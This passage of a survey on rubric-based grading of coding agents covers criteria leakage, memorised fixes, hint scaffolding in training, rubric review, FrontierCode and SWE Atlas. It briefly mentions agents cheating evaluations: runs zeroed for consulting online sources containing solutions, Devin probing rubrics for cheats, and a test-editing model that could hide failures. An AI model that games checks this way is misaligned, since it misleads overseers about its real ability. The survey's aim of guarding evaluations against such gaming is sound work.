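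*UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark that tests coding agents in conversations with users, looks for such leaks after each batch of runs. An auditing agent checks the records against a 13-item list. One item covers hidden tests or acceptance lists that reached the coding agent, and another covers wording or links from the original issue or pull request. The researchers also read the records and add rules for new kinds of failure, which takes about one person-day per batch. They treat a score as untrustworthy only if the flagged behaviour changed the final verdict. This avoids discarding runs over harmless leaks, but it can be hard to tell what an agent would have done without the leaked information.

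Information can also flow from the attempts to the rubric. A generator that sees the attempts may write criteria that distinguish those patches but miss what the task requires. Gerek and colleagues therefore have each rubric written before the judge sees any patch. Yao and colleagues instead let their generator see earlier attempts and their test results, which helps it target mistakes that policies actually make. But ranking those same attempts well is weak evidence that the criteria are good, so testing the criteria requires new attempts.

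Gerek and colleagues also hide the weights from the judge, which might otherwise choose its verdicts to produce the total it thought the patch deserved. An evaluator can test for this by grading the same patches with and without the weights in view. In their setup, information is divided as follows:

| Information | Rubric generator | Judge | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | yes | yes | yes |
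| Code before the fix | yes | only what the diff shows | yes |
| Reference patch | only a clue to its length | no | no |
| Candidate patches | no | the one it is grading | its own |
| Criteria | writes them | yes | no |
| Weights | sets them | no | no |

### Criteria that repeat the task

A policy may also score well because the task text already states the criteria. For example, the issue behind django-10914 asks for a default upload permission of `0o644`, so a criterion that requires this default only repeats the issue. Meeting it shows that the agent can follow an instruction, but not that it can work out an unstated requirement.

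In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of leakage in a dataset about research plans, not software. They turned scientific papers into training tasks, taking each question from the paper's goal and background and the reference answer from its method and experiments. They then showed DeepSeek-V4-Flash each question with its criteria and asked which criteria it could infer from the question alone. It judged that it could infer 3.73% of the criteria in PaperGym's training data and between 11.90% and 34.10% in five other datasets. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on the judgment of a single model, which had also written PaperGym's criteria.

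Leaked criteria are a bigger problem for research plans than for code. A plan can often satisfy a leaked criterion by paraphrasing the question, whereas an agent working on django-10914 still has to find the setting and change it correctly. An evaluator can run the same test on a software rubric by showing a model the issue and the criteria without the code. Criteria that repeat the issue often cover the main purpose of the task, so it is better to keep them and report the score on the other criteria separately.

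### When a low leakage rate is a bad sign

A criterion that nobody could infer from the issue alone may test whether the agent understood the code, or it may be unfair. To tell which, the evaluator has to ask whether a developer could infer it from the issue and the code together.

| Criterion | Inferable from the issue alone? | Inferable from the issue and the code? |
|---|---|---|
| The program reads the timeout from its settings | yes | yes |
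| The timeout setting applies at both call sites | no | yes |
| In django-16667, an oversized date returns "0-0-0" | no | no |

The call-site criterion and the "0-0-0" criterion affect a leakage rate equally, because neither can be inferred from the issue alone. But the call-site criterion is probably the most informative one in the timeout rubric, while the "0-0-0" criterion would reject almost every reasonable patch. A rubric made up entirely of arbitrary criteria like "0-0-0" would have a leakage rate of zero.

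PaperGym may have some of this problem. On its benchmark for new methods, the best of six large general-purpose models met only 36.59% of the criteria. Research planning may be that hard, but some criteria may also describe one team's choice among several good methods. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 13.19 on this benchmark after training on criteria written from the question alone, 12.29 after training on criteria written with the reference answer in view, and 14.16 after training on a combination. The differences are small, but they suggest that criteria are not better for training just because they are harder to infer.

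### Models that remember the fix

Removing version history does not prevent leakage if a model learned the fix in training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. A rubric generator that has memorised a fix might require the reference patch's approach even when it isn't given the patch, and a judge might favour code that resembles what it saw in training.

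It is hard to tell from a single rubric whether the generator used a memorised fix. In django-14122, two criteria prescribed the reference patch's mechanism, which the generator could have memorised or derived from the code. In django-16667, the rubric required fallback text that the reference patch does not use, so the generator evidently did not rely on a memorised fix there.

Gerek and colleagues looked for signs of memory across the whole benchmark. For each task, they divided the patches that passed the tests into those that resembled the reference patch and those that didn't. They then calculated the AUROC for each group, which measures how reliably the rubric scored its patches above the failing patches for the same task. If the rubrics did little more than recognise the reference patch, the AUROC for the patches that didn't resemble it would be close to 0.5, which is chance level.

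They measured resemblance in two ways, using only the source code each patch added. One measure looks for exact copies of the reference patch's lines, ignoring spaces. The other breaks the code into tokens (names, symbols and so on), replaces most names and all numbers and text with placeholders, and looks for the reference patch's three-token sequences. This means it can detect a copy with renamed variables. A patch counted as written differently if it contained less than half of the reference patch's lines or sequences.

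| Measure | Share written differently | AUROC, resembling the reference | AUROC, written differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token sequences | 38% | 0.872 | 0.763 |
| Whole lines | 62% | 0.884 | 0.800 |

The rubrics clearly did more than recognise the reference patch, but they were less reliable for correct patches written differently. Differences between tasks do not explain this, because the gap in the token measure was slightly wider, at 0.885 against 0.759, on the 198 tasks that had both kinds of passing patch. Patches resembling the reference also scored 0.095 higher on average, with the largest difference on criteria about which code to change.

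The check cannot show whether the generator remembered the fix or read the code and expected the same edit that the developers made. Text similarity is also only a rough guide to whether two patches take different approaches.

Gerek and colleagues say the check limits how much any memory of the fix could have helped. That seems too strong, because the check covers only memory of how the fix was written. A generator might also remember what the fix does, such as handling a case that the issue omits, and write a criterion that any correct patch could meet. This would raise the AUROC for differently written patches too, so a generator with no memory of the fix might score below 0.763.

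A stronger safeguard is to use tasks whose fixes appeared after both the generator and the judge were trained. Comparing results on these tasks with results on similar older ones would also be a better test for memorization. However, such tasks become outdated with each new generation of models. Tasks from private repositories stay useful longer if their code stays out of training data.

### Hints that trainers withdraw

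Trainers sometimes show a policy the grading criteria on purpose, to get good attempts that it would rarely produce alone, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy tries. Unlike with accidental leakage, the trainers know which attempts had help and can later measure the policy without it.

RuscaRL, the method that Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, introduced, calls these hints scaffolding. The policy attempts each task several times with different numbers of criteria in its prompt. For attempt i in a group of G, the share of the criteria shown is

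λ = (G − i)/(G − 1) × 1/(1 + exp(α(t − t₀))),

where t is the completed fraction of training, t₀ is the point at which the hints have fallen by half, and α sets how quickly they disappear. With a group of eight and a rubric of ten criteria, the attempts at the start of training see 10, 9, 7, 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0 criteria. The different levels of help make the attempts more varied, so their scores are less likely to be equal. With the researchers' preferred values of α = 125 and t₀ = 0.2, nearly all the hints disappear between 16% and 24% of the way through training.

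The judge grades every attempt against the full rubric. The policy update then treats each attempt as if the policy had written it from the task alone, so a good answer written with hints becomes more likely even when the hints are absent. In the timeout example, the hint about both call sites might lead the policy to search for every network request, and training would make that search more likely on tasks without the hint.

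Zhou and colleagues tested RuscaRL on medical questions, writing and instruction-following, but not on software. On 500 medical conversations, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23.4 before training, 52.0 after ordinary rubric training and 56.4 after RuscaRL training. A method that always showed the full rubric during training reached only 36.8. The researchers suggest that a policy always given the rubric comes to depend on it and responds less to the task itself.

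### A teacher that sees the rubric

In rubric-guided self-distillation, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, the policy never receives the rubric. The policy, or student, writes one answer from the prompt alone. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, receives the prompt, the rubric and the student's answer. At each point in the answer, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore learns from every token instead of a single score, and training needs no judge.

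Averaged over four models and two benchmarks per subject, this method raised scores by 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science. Ordinary rubric training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised them by 5.9 and 4.5, but it needed 16 attempts per prompt in each pass through the data, and about a million calls to the judge for the medical questions. In a comparison on one of the four models, a stronger judge made ordinary training clearly better on science, at 39.2 against 35.9.

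Rezaei and colleagues estimate that the student learned only a small part of what the teacher gained from seeing the rubric, about 20% in medicine and 11% in science. The figures are rough because the untrained models scored differently in the two comparisons. Qwen-2.5-7B, for instance, scored 33.0% in one and 25.1% in the other.

Information about the rubric can still leak through the teacher. When models reason before answering, the teacher's reasoning may refer to criteria the student has never seen, and the student may learn to imitate those references. Rezaei and colleagues therefore train only on the final answer, which improved results by 2 to 4 points.

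*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a later study, found less benefit from both methods. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 31.9 on a medical benchmark after either RuscaRL or ordinary rubric training. On separate criteria about whether answers were appropriate for the patient, ordinary training cut the model's score from 54.1 to 26.0, and RuscaRL cut it by about as much. Self-distillation lowered the model's average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 36.6, though the researchers let the model generate less text in this training than with the other methods. Withdrawing the rubric keeps the model from depending on it but does not correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

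### The self-internalization gap

The warning sign described in the previous section, which Mahmoud and colleagues call the self-internalization gap, compares how likely a policy is to write the same answers with and without the rubric in view. For ten answers to each of 300 questions, all written with the rubric in the prompt, the gap is

Δ = average of (ℓ_without − ℓ_with),

where each ℓ is the average log-probability per token of an answer. If the values for an answer are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, which means that its tokens are typically about 26% less likely without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's answers without the rubric become more like those it writes with the rubric in view.

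In the four training runs, the gap correlated with the scores from the panel of stronger judges at 0.91 to 0.97, so it can indicate when to stop.

The gap might also help detect leakage, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not use it for that. If the ordinary prompt already contained the rubric, or the task text already stated the criteria, adding the rubric would change little, so a gap close to zero before training would be a reason to inspect the prompts. The measure requires access to the policy's token probabilities and cannot show whether the criteria are good.

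### Does any hint invalidate the reward?

A strict view is that a policy should never see any criterion that contributes to its reward. The argument goes like this:

1. The reward should reflect what the policy can do by itself.
2. A policy that has seen a criterion can meet it without working out that the task requires it.
3. The judge gives the same reward in either case.
4. Therefore, a reward earned with a hint does not reflect what the policy can do by itself, and is invalid.

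One reply is that a human contributor would also be told the requirement. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that models tested on SWE-bench Verified receive what a repository maintainer would see: the issue and the code before the fix. But maintainers can also talk to each other. Giving an agent the exact warning text that scikit-learn-14520 requires would not spoil the measurement, because the developers settled the wording in discussion and no one could have worked it out from the issue and code.

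The reply does not justify every hint. Maintainers would expect a contributor to the timeout task to find the second call site, so pointing it out would remove much of the difficulty. Human contributors also don't normally receive a complete, weighted list of what reviewers will check.

In training, the weak point is the step from premise 3 to the conclusion. The reward for an attempt with hints only has to measure whether the attempt is good, because the trainer can measure the policy's own ability later on new tasks without hints. Hints can still teach the wrong lesson if they contain facts that the policy could not discover. A hint about "0-0-0" would teach the policy to produce that text without a reason it could apply to other tasks. Evaluators should therefore disclose requirements that nobody could work out, while trainers should give temporary hints only about requirements that the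 policy could learn to find.

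## What human validation costs and what it improves

Only someone who knows the code can decide whether a criterion copies the known fix or asks for something a developer could have worked out. Several teams have had engineers do this, with work ranging from editing a model's draft to spending more than 40 hours on each task. There is good evidence that engineers improve rubrics by removing bad criteria, but much less evidence that they notice missing ones.

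### How far engineers agree

It helps to know how well people agree about patches before asking them to correct rubrics. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google had three engineers from their own team grade 52 patches for five bugs. The bugs had been found by sanitizers, which are tools that watch a running program for faults such as reading memory before the program has stored anything in it. All 52 patches made the failing test pass. Each engineer read the bug report and the accepted fix, wrote a rubric, and marked every patch as valid or invalid.

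The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of patches on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one approves a patch. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If two raters each approve half the patches, they will agree on about half by luck, so actual agreement on 80% gives (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss's kappa is for three or more.

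Using their own rubrics, the three engineers agreed with a kappa of only 0.31. If each had approved half the patches, that would mean any two of them agreed on about 66% of the patches. They disagreed about the cause of a bug, whether to tolerate unnecessary changes, and non-functional requirements, and they sometimes misread the code.

Much of the disagreement came from the rubrics. When each engineer graded the patches again with a colleague's rubric, the new verdicts agreed with that engineer's earlier ones at a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49. Two engineers who used the same rubric agreed more, at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.84.

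The engineers discussed their disagreements and designed a template covering the cause of the bug, a list of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. They then wrote one shared rubric per bug. When three new raters used these rubrics on the same 52 patches, their agreement was 0.66. The engineers already knew which patches were contentious when they wrote the rubrics, which may have raised that score. But on a later set of 115 patches, agreement among raters using shared rubrics was 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, so most of the improvement seems real.

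Raters can still agree on a wrong verdict if they share a faulty rubric. The paper's sample rubric is for a bug in which a class had a new variable with no initial value. It requires the patch to set the value where the class declares the variable. Setting the same value in every constructor, the code that creates objects of the class, should also fix the bug, but raters who followed the rubric would all reject that patch. Google may have good reasons to prefer setting the value in the declaration, but kappa does not measure whether the requirement is fair.

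### Editing 50 drafts

Shi and colleagues next had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft rubrics for 50 sanitizer bugs, using the template, the bug description and the accepted fix. One developer edited each draft and wrote down the reasons, and a second developer confirmed the edits. The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts (88%). The median edit was 14% of the draft's length, and the largest was 70%.

| Reason for editing | Rubrics affected |
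|---|---|
| Remove demands that a correct fix need not meet | 31 |
| Allow fixes that differ from the accepted one | 10 |
| Correct factual errors, such as a wrong cause | 9 |
| Clarify what the fix should cover | 6 |
| Standardise wording and format | 5 |

Deletions affected 39 rubrics, rewording 14 and additions only 3. The deleted items were typically demands for extra tests, comments or dependencies.

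The researchers did not record how long the validation took, though they plan to study the time and effort involved. The size of the edits is a poor measure of that effort, because a reviewer who deletes one sentence may first have spent half an hour checking the other twenty against the code.

### What the edits changed

To see whether the edits mattered, Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 115 patches for 48 of the bugs. Every patch passed the test that had exposed its bug. Three of the researchers also graded each patch and discussed disagreements until they agreed, finding 44 patches valid and 71 invalid. In the table, recall is the share of valid patches that the judge accepted, and precision is the share of accepted patches that were valid.

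| What the judge was given | Kappa with consensus | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited rubric | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Unedited draft | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Draft written without the template | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Accepted fix, no rubric | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

An unedited draft rubric was no better than showing the judge the accepted fix. A team that generates rubrics from reference patches and never reviews them may therefore gain nothing from using them.

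Converted back into numbers of patches, the percentages show that with the draft rubrics the judge accepted 29 of the 44 valid patches and 19 of the 71 invalid ones. With the edited rubrics, it accepted 41 valid patches and 22 invalid ones. Precision rose only because correct acceptances grew faster than wrong ones. Shi and colleagues say that the edits also removed errors that had led the judge to accept invalid patches. That may be true of individual patches, but overall the judge became more lenient. This was the right change, because the judge had rejected a third of the valid patches when using the drafts.

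The comparison also favours the edited rubrics because the human raters used them too. If an edited rubric lacked a requirement, the raters and the judge could easily both overlook it, and their agreement would count as a success. Raters without a shared rubric would provide an independent check, but such raters agreed poorly in the first experiment. Evidence from outside the study, such as whether a team merged a patch and later had to repair it, would be a better test.

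### Why there were so few additions

Only three additions in 50 rubrics could mean that the drafts were nearly complete. The generator had seen the accepted fix, many sanitizer bugs need only a small repair, and each draft ran to about 2,000 characters, so the model might well have listed everything that matters and a good deal more.

The other explanation is that the reviewers could not see what was missing, since nobody in this study listed the requirements independently before reading the draft. The researchers attributed 10 of the judge's 25 errors to the judge overlooking requirements in the rubric, 9 to differing views of unnecessary changes, and 6 to rubrics that were unclear, contradictory or incomplete. Few errors were therefore linked to omissions, but raters who worked from the same rubrics would have had difficulty noticing any.

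Reviewers' edits seem to have created some gaps in the rubrics. For example, reviewers deleted the demand that "changes must be minimal" as superfluous. Unnecessary changes then accounted for 9 of the 34 patches on which the human raters initially disagreed, as well as the 9 judge errors. Shi and colleagues propose a universal rule that any patch with unnecessary changes is invalid. That would settle the disagreements, but it would also reject a sound fix for one stray edit. It would be fairer to specify in each rubric which extra changes are harmful.

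The study's results are consistent with both explanations. A simple experiment could distinguish between them by removing requirements from some drafts before the reviewers see them and counting how many the reviewers put back. Until someone does this, the 88% figure is good evidence that drafts need pruning but little evidence about their coverage.

### FrontierCode: testing the rubric with patches

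Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had people do far more of the work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and the criteria, and Cognition reports that they spent over 40 hours on each task. That comes to at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

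The criteria cover the agent's code, its tests and the size of its changes. Some are ordinary tests or commands, and a language model judges others, such as whether the code is idiomatic. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes before the fix does not detect the bug. Another has a model adapt the reference tests to the names in the agent's patch. This would help with tasks like pylint-4551, where the tests import a helper function by name. However, a model that edits tests could also hide a real failure.

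Each criterion is either a blocker, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or a non-blocker, which affects only the quality score. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

Maintainers must explain the reason for every criterion and test their own rubric. First they write a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and try to make it pass, and Devin looks for further ways to cheat. Next they write a correct solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the rubric unfairly rejects it. Finally they write four solutions of different quality, which should get scores spread between 0 and 100%. A team leader and a Cognition researcher then review each task, and the researchers also solve a random sample of the tasks themselves.

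The configurable-timeout rubric shows why it is useful to test a rubric on four solutions. An empty patch scores 0.4, a patch that documents the setting but applies it only to downloads scores 0.8, one that also covers uploads but has no documentation scores 0.9, and a complete patch scores 1.0. An author who saw these scores would notice at once that the rubric gives too much credit to an empty patch and to a half-finished fix. Making the criterion about both call sites a blocker would reduce the first two scores to zero and leave the other two unchanged.

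This kind of testing catches faults that are hard to see by reading. The author has to think about patches, and a patch that scores well but does not work proves that the rubric has a gap. But a rubric author who has never thought of uploads will probably not write a cheating patch that exploits them. Attempts by other people, or by several different agents, are more likely to expose what the author missed.

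### When taste becomes over-specification

In one FrontierCode task, from the C++ project jsonschema, the agent must write a function `LOG_WARNING()` that adds the prefix "warning:" and prints to standard error, the channel for error messages, and must use it wherever the program prints a warning. Some warnings have several lines, and a blocker requires the patch to send every line through `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to standard error (`std::cerr`). The patch scores zero even though the user sees the same output.

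The argument for the criterion is about maintenance. Lu and colleagues point out that the model's version works only as long as `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` write to the same place. If someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there, and the rest would still appear on the screen. The task also says to "encapsulate all warning logs", and the later lines are surely part of the warning.

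The argument against it is that the same task requires the agent to use the function for every instance of "warning: <message>", and only the first line has that prefix. The task's guidelines do not cover multi-line messages. A human contributor would get a review comment and could correct the code in a minute or two, but the agent gets no second attempt and loses all credit.

The criterion is reasonable because it names a real consequence that a developer could foresee from the task and the code. Whether it should be a blocker is more doubtful and depends on whether the maintainers would refuse to merge the patch. METR's study of maintainers' decisions is a reason to ask more than one of them. The team leader and the Cognition researcher can judge whether the argument makes sense, but they are less able to say whether the project would insist on the criterion.

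The exact wording of a criterion also matters. "Every line of a warning goes to the stream that `LOG_WARNING()` returns" expresses the maintenance concern and allows both one long chained statement and a patch that stores the stream in a variable and prints each line to it. "Uses a single chained `LOG_WARNING()` call" is over-specified because it turns a style preference into a requirement, and it would reject the second patch even though that patch avoids the problem.

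The example also shows a limit of testing with alternative solutions. Opus 4.8's patch is an alternative solution with the same behaviour, but the maintainer judged it invalid. The test can only protect solutions that the rubric's author already considers acceptable.

### Cognition's error rates and scores

Cognition's main evidence that this effort helps is an 81% figure, which it describes in two ways. In the summary of its FrontierCode announcement, it reports an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Later in the announcement, it reports 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks. A false positive is a wrong patch that the grader accepts, while misclassifications also include correct patches that it rejects.

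The difference matters because adding blockers, even unfair ones, nearly always reduces false positives. If the figure covers only false positives, it shows that FrontierCode is strict, but it would have to cover both kinds of error to show that the benchmark is accurate. Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

The benchmark has changed twice since June. The first revision gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet, such as consulting a source that contains the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also emphasises what Cognition calls thoroughness, which includes fixing every instance of a bug when the prompt mentions only one, as with the second call site in the timeout example.

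| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

OpenAI has since released newer models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

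Cognition presents the wider gaps between models as a strength. Wider gaps make the ranking clearer, but harder tasks and stricter blockers would widen them even if the blockers were unfair.

Reviewing the tasks improved the reference solutions as well as the rubrics. In version 2.0, the reference differs from the project's merged change in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in the first version. Reviewers often found subtle edge cases that the merged code had missed. During one automated audit, an agent found a security hole in a project's published code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. A rubric written on the assumption that the merged patch was correct would have allowed that hole.

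### SWE Atlas: three experts vote on each criterion

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) also uses expert-written rubrics. The benchmark comes from Scale AI and has the same lead author as Agentic Rubrics. Of its 284 tasks, 124 involve answering questions about a codebase, 90 involve writing new tests and 70 involve refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour). Refactoring tasks have 17.4 criteria on average. A patch succeeds only if it passes the tests and meets every criterion labelled must-have.

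Three experts independently audit each finished task, and the team drops a criterion if at least two of them call it invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Requiring two votes prevents one reviewer's taste from deciding whether a criterion is dropped. Because the audit can only remove criteria, it improves validity but not coverage.

Some prescriptive criteria seem to have survived validation. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* page on refactoring shows a task that asks the agent to move the code for deleting a custom domain into "a dedicated utility function". One must-have criterion requires a function named `delete_custom_domain` in the file `app/custom_domain_utils.py`, but the task as printed gives neither name. Such a criterion would be fair in the benchmark's many refactoring tasks that specify an interface, but here a patch that put an equally good function in another file would fail the whole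 task.

Under the judge's instructions, anything after "such as" is an example, not a requirement, so a solution can use a different location and still meet a criterion that specifies "a shared package such as `pkg/writers/buffer/`". An author could fix the criterion about the deletion function in a few seconds by rewording it the same way.

The judge applied the criteria reliably. On 200 human gradings, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people at a kappa of 0.88, GPT-5 at 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.78. These figures are not comparable with the 0.57 in Google's study, where the judge gave a single verdict on the whole patch.

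On refactoring tasks, models passed the tests 15 to 40 percentage points more often than they met all the must-have rubric criteria. *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) lists missed call sites and leftover dead code among the common failures, which existing tests would rarely detect. Some of the gap may come from criteria like the one about the deletion function, but nobody has published a breakdown.

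The time experts spend on each task also limits how many tasks a benchmark can include. Claude Fable 5 leads Scale AI's refactoring leaderboard with 54.8%, but with only 70 tasks the margin of error is almost 7 points. Six entries, with scores as low as 42.4%, share first place. The leaderboard might have distinguished those models better if the experts had spent less time polishing each rubric and covered more tasks.

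### What review costs per patch

The cost of a reviewed rubric depends mainly on how many patches share it:

cost per graded patch = (G + H)/n + J,

where G is the cost of generating the rubric, H is the cost of human review, n is the number of patches graded with it and J is the cost of judging one patch. Model costs reported for generated rubrics suggest about $0.25 for G and $0.005 for J. No study gives a reliable value for H. The table assumes either $50, which would pay for half an hour at $100 an hour, or $4,000, which would pay for FrontierCode's 40 hours at the same rate.

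| Patches per task (n) | No review | $50 of review | $4,000 of expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.26 | $50.26 | $4,000.26 |
| 16 | $0.02 | $3.15 | $250.02 |
| 100 | $0.01 | $0.51 | $40.01 |
| 10,000 | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.41 |

Reviewing the rubric accounts for nearly the whole cost when there are 16 attempts at a task, but adds only half a cent per patch when there are 10,000. For a single patch, a developer would do better to read the patch than to review the rubric. If reading a patch takes 15 minutes and costs $25, reviewing the rubric is cheaper from the third patch onwards, though the judge will make more mistakes than the developer.

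The low cost at 10,000 patches is a little misleading for training, where a policy usually makes fewer attempts at each of many tasks. With 2,000 tasks and 64 attempts at each, the cost is about $0.79 per patch, but review costs $100,000 in total. Teams also have to pay again when the requirements change.

In Google's results, the judge made 34 errors on 115 patches with the draft rubrics and 25 with the edited ones, so editing prevented about eight errors per 100 patches. If that rate held elsewhere, spending $50 to review a task's rubric would work out to about $40 per prevented error if the rubric were used on 16 patches, and about six cents if it were used on 10,000. These are guesses based on one small study with an older model, but they suggest that review is hard to justify for a rubric that a team will use only a few times.

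### Where limited review is best spent

A reviewer with little time could start with recurring faults. Unnecessary demands appeared in 31 of Google's 50 drafts, so reading ten drafts would probably reveal most of the patterns. The team could then change the generator's instructions once instead of deleting the same sentence from every rubric. The reviewer should then read a fresh batch to see whether the change worked, since similar instructions did not clearly help Gerek and colleagues.

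Within a single rubric, blockers and heavily weighted criteria deserve attention first, because a bad blocker makes a correct patch fail, while a bad criterion worth one point in 20 changes the score only slightly. Checking the rubric against two patches is a low-effort version of Cognition's method. When an agent has already made 16 attempts, the reviewer can use the highest-scoring attempt that fails the tests and the lowest-scoring one that passes. Each indicates a mistake in either the grading or the tests.

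Reviewers should spend part of their time listing requirements before they open the draft, since this is the only one of these activities aimed directly at omissions. They can do this for only a sample of tasks, which would show whether the generator regularly omits something, such as second call sites. Its instructions could then cover that too.

Which of the judge's verdicts are worth rechecking by hand depends on whether anyone has edited the rubrics. With the edited rubrics in Google's study, 22 of the judge's 63 acceptances were wrong, but only 3 of its 52 rejections were, so it made sense to recheck the acceptances and trust the rejections. With the unedited drafts, 15 of 67 rejections were wrong. A team that skipped the editing and rechecked only the accepted patches would miss those 15 valid patches.

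Shi and colleagues suggest having the judge flag its low-confidence verdicts and asking people to review only those. Fourteen of the judge's 22 wrong acceptances were on patches that had also divided the human raters, so flagging hard cases could direct reviewers to many of its mistakes. The other eight were on patches that all three raters had independently called invalid. The judge might well have been confident about those, in which case only a random check of its verdicts would find them.
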